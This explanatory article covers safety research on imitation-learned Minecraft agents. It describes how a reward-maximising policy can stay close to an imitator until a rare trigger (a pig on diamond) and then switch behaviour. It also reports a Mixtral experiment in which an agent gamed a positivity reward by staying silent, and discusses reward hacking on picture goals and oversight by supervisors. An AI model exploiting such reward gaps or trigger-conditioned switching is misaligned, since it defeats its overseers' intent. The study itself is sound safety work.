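For any program that predicts Minecraft players well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until a pig stands on a block of diamond, and from then on predicts that the players will do whatever earns the most reward. If no recording shows a pig on a block of diamond, the two programs predict the recordings equally well, so the recordings can't lower the longer program's weight relative to the shorter one's.

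If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the imitator gives these switching programs a combined share of at least 2^−Δ. An agent that starts maximising reward after the event therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 0.69Δ, however long it continues. If Δ is 1,000, the limit is about 690, which is huge for a single action. But at 20 actions per second, an agent takes 1.7 million actions in a day, so the average over that day is at most about 0.0004 per action.

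More recordings help very little. They make it harder to find a simple event that has never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The result shows that a reward-maximising policy can satisfy the constraint, but not that training will find one. Such a policy is dangerous only if the reward differs from what people want and the agent is clever enough to exploit the difference. No real imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which would require unlimited computing power. Cohen and colleagues present the ideal case as a warning about what could happen as real systems reason more carefully and open-mindedly.

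A strict limit on the total penalty would also help. In the example above, a limit of 20 over the agent's lifetime would rule out a switch with a penalty of 690. But an allowance of 0.01 per action adds up to more than 17,000 in a day, so developers need to track the total. A strict limit also makes it harder for the agent to learn anything useful.

Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues considered *total variation distance*, which uses differences between probabilities instead of their ratios. With that constraint, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect.

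### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a real imitator, the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent also started from Mixtral, and its total divergence from Mixtral could be at most 10 or 20 per conversation.

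With a divergence limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Because each conversation had a fixed length, silence left room for many more replies, and the agent even removed blank lines to fit in more. Most of the divergence came at the start. Once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost none.

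With a divergence limit of 10, the agent managed this only some of the time, which is still a large departure from human behaviour. A total divergence of 10 can make a behaviour certain only if the imitator gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing to a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the agent with a limit of 20 in 89% of comparisons, and above the agent with a limit of 10 in 85%. In longer conversations, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a limit of 10 and rose with a limit of 20.

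The experiment supports the claim that reward training can push an imitator towards simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. A cloned game policy might also behave differently from a language model. The same test would be fairly easy to run on a game policy, since researchers can count how often players do something and compare that with how often the trained agent does it.

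### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every model of the demonstrators that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Whatever probability remains is the chance that it asks a person what to do. Suppose three models are plausible when the agent meets a villager:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitator |
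|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Trade | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attack | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.20 |

If one of the three models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. A penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one for departing from the demonstrators. If the demonstrators never attack villagers, no policy with a finite penalty can attack them either.

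Requests for help also become rare over time. Cohen and other colleagues had earlier proved that the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking is finite.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability among them, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the networks might miss the same possibility. The method may also limit an agent that could otherwise do much better than people.

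The proposal is harder to apply to web video. The people in the videos can't answer questions, so someone else would have to, and a game that needs 20 actions per second leaves no time to ask. The guarantee also protects only against things the demonstrators never do, so it would not stop an agent from emptying other players' chests if the players in its videos do that.

### Training on goals and preferences

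Developers can also try to specify what they want more precisely. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) trains Minecraft agents on large numbers of automatically generated tasks. The goal of each task is an object outlined in a picture taken from a different viewpoint. The outline should make it clearer which tree the user means, but it doesn't specify how the agent should treat a villager standing next to that tree.

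Picture goals like Pan's can also lead to reward hacking. Suppose the picture shows a stone wall filling the screen. The user wants the agent to build a wall, but the agent could produce almost the same picture by walking up to an existing one. Pantograph hopes that reinforcement learning from video will eventually produce models that outperform people in many areas. Acting like a person would no longer be enough to make such a model safe.

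Preference training deals with conduct more directly. People watch pairs of clips of the agent's play and choose the one they prefer. A model then learns a score r for each clip, so that the chance of someone preferring clip A to clip B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If nine out of ten people prefer a clip in which the agent leaves the villager alone to one in which it attacks, the clips' scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2. Using these scores as the reward, with β = 0.5, divides the odds of an attack by 9² = 81. An agent that attacked in 30% of episodes would then attack in about 0.5%. The exponential tilt can therefore suppress common bad behaviour as well as amplify rare cases of it.

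This works only for behaviour that the scores reflect. If an attack happens in one episode in 500, most samples of 100 clips won't include one, and the model has to extrapolate from people's judgements of other behaviour. The learned score is also an imperfect reward, so an agent trained hard enough to maximise it may find behaviour that scores well but that people would dislike. Collecting new comparisons as the agent changes would reveal some of these cases.

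People can also supervise an agent while it acts. Faldor and colleagues describe a team of language-model agents that played Minecraft. Researchers could follow the run on a live dashboard and stop it at any time, though they never needed to. Those agents acted by writing programs, which a person can read. A cloned policy produces only key presses and mouse movements, so a supervisor has to judge its intentions from what it does on screen.
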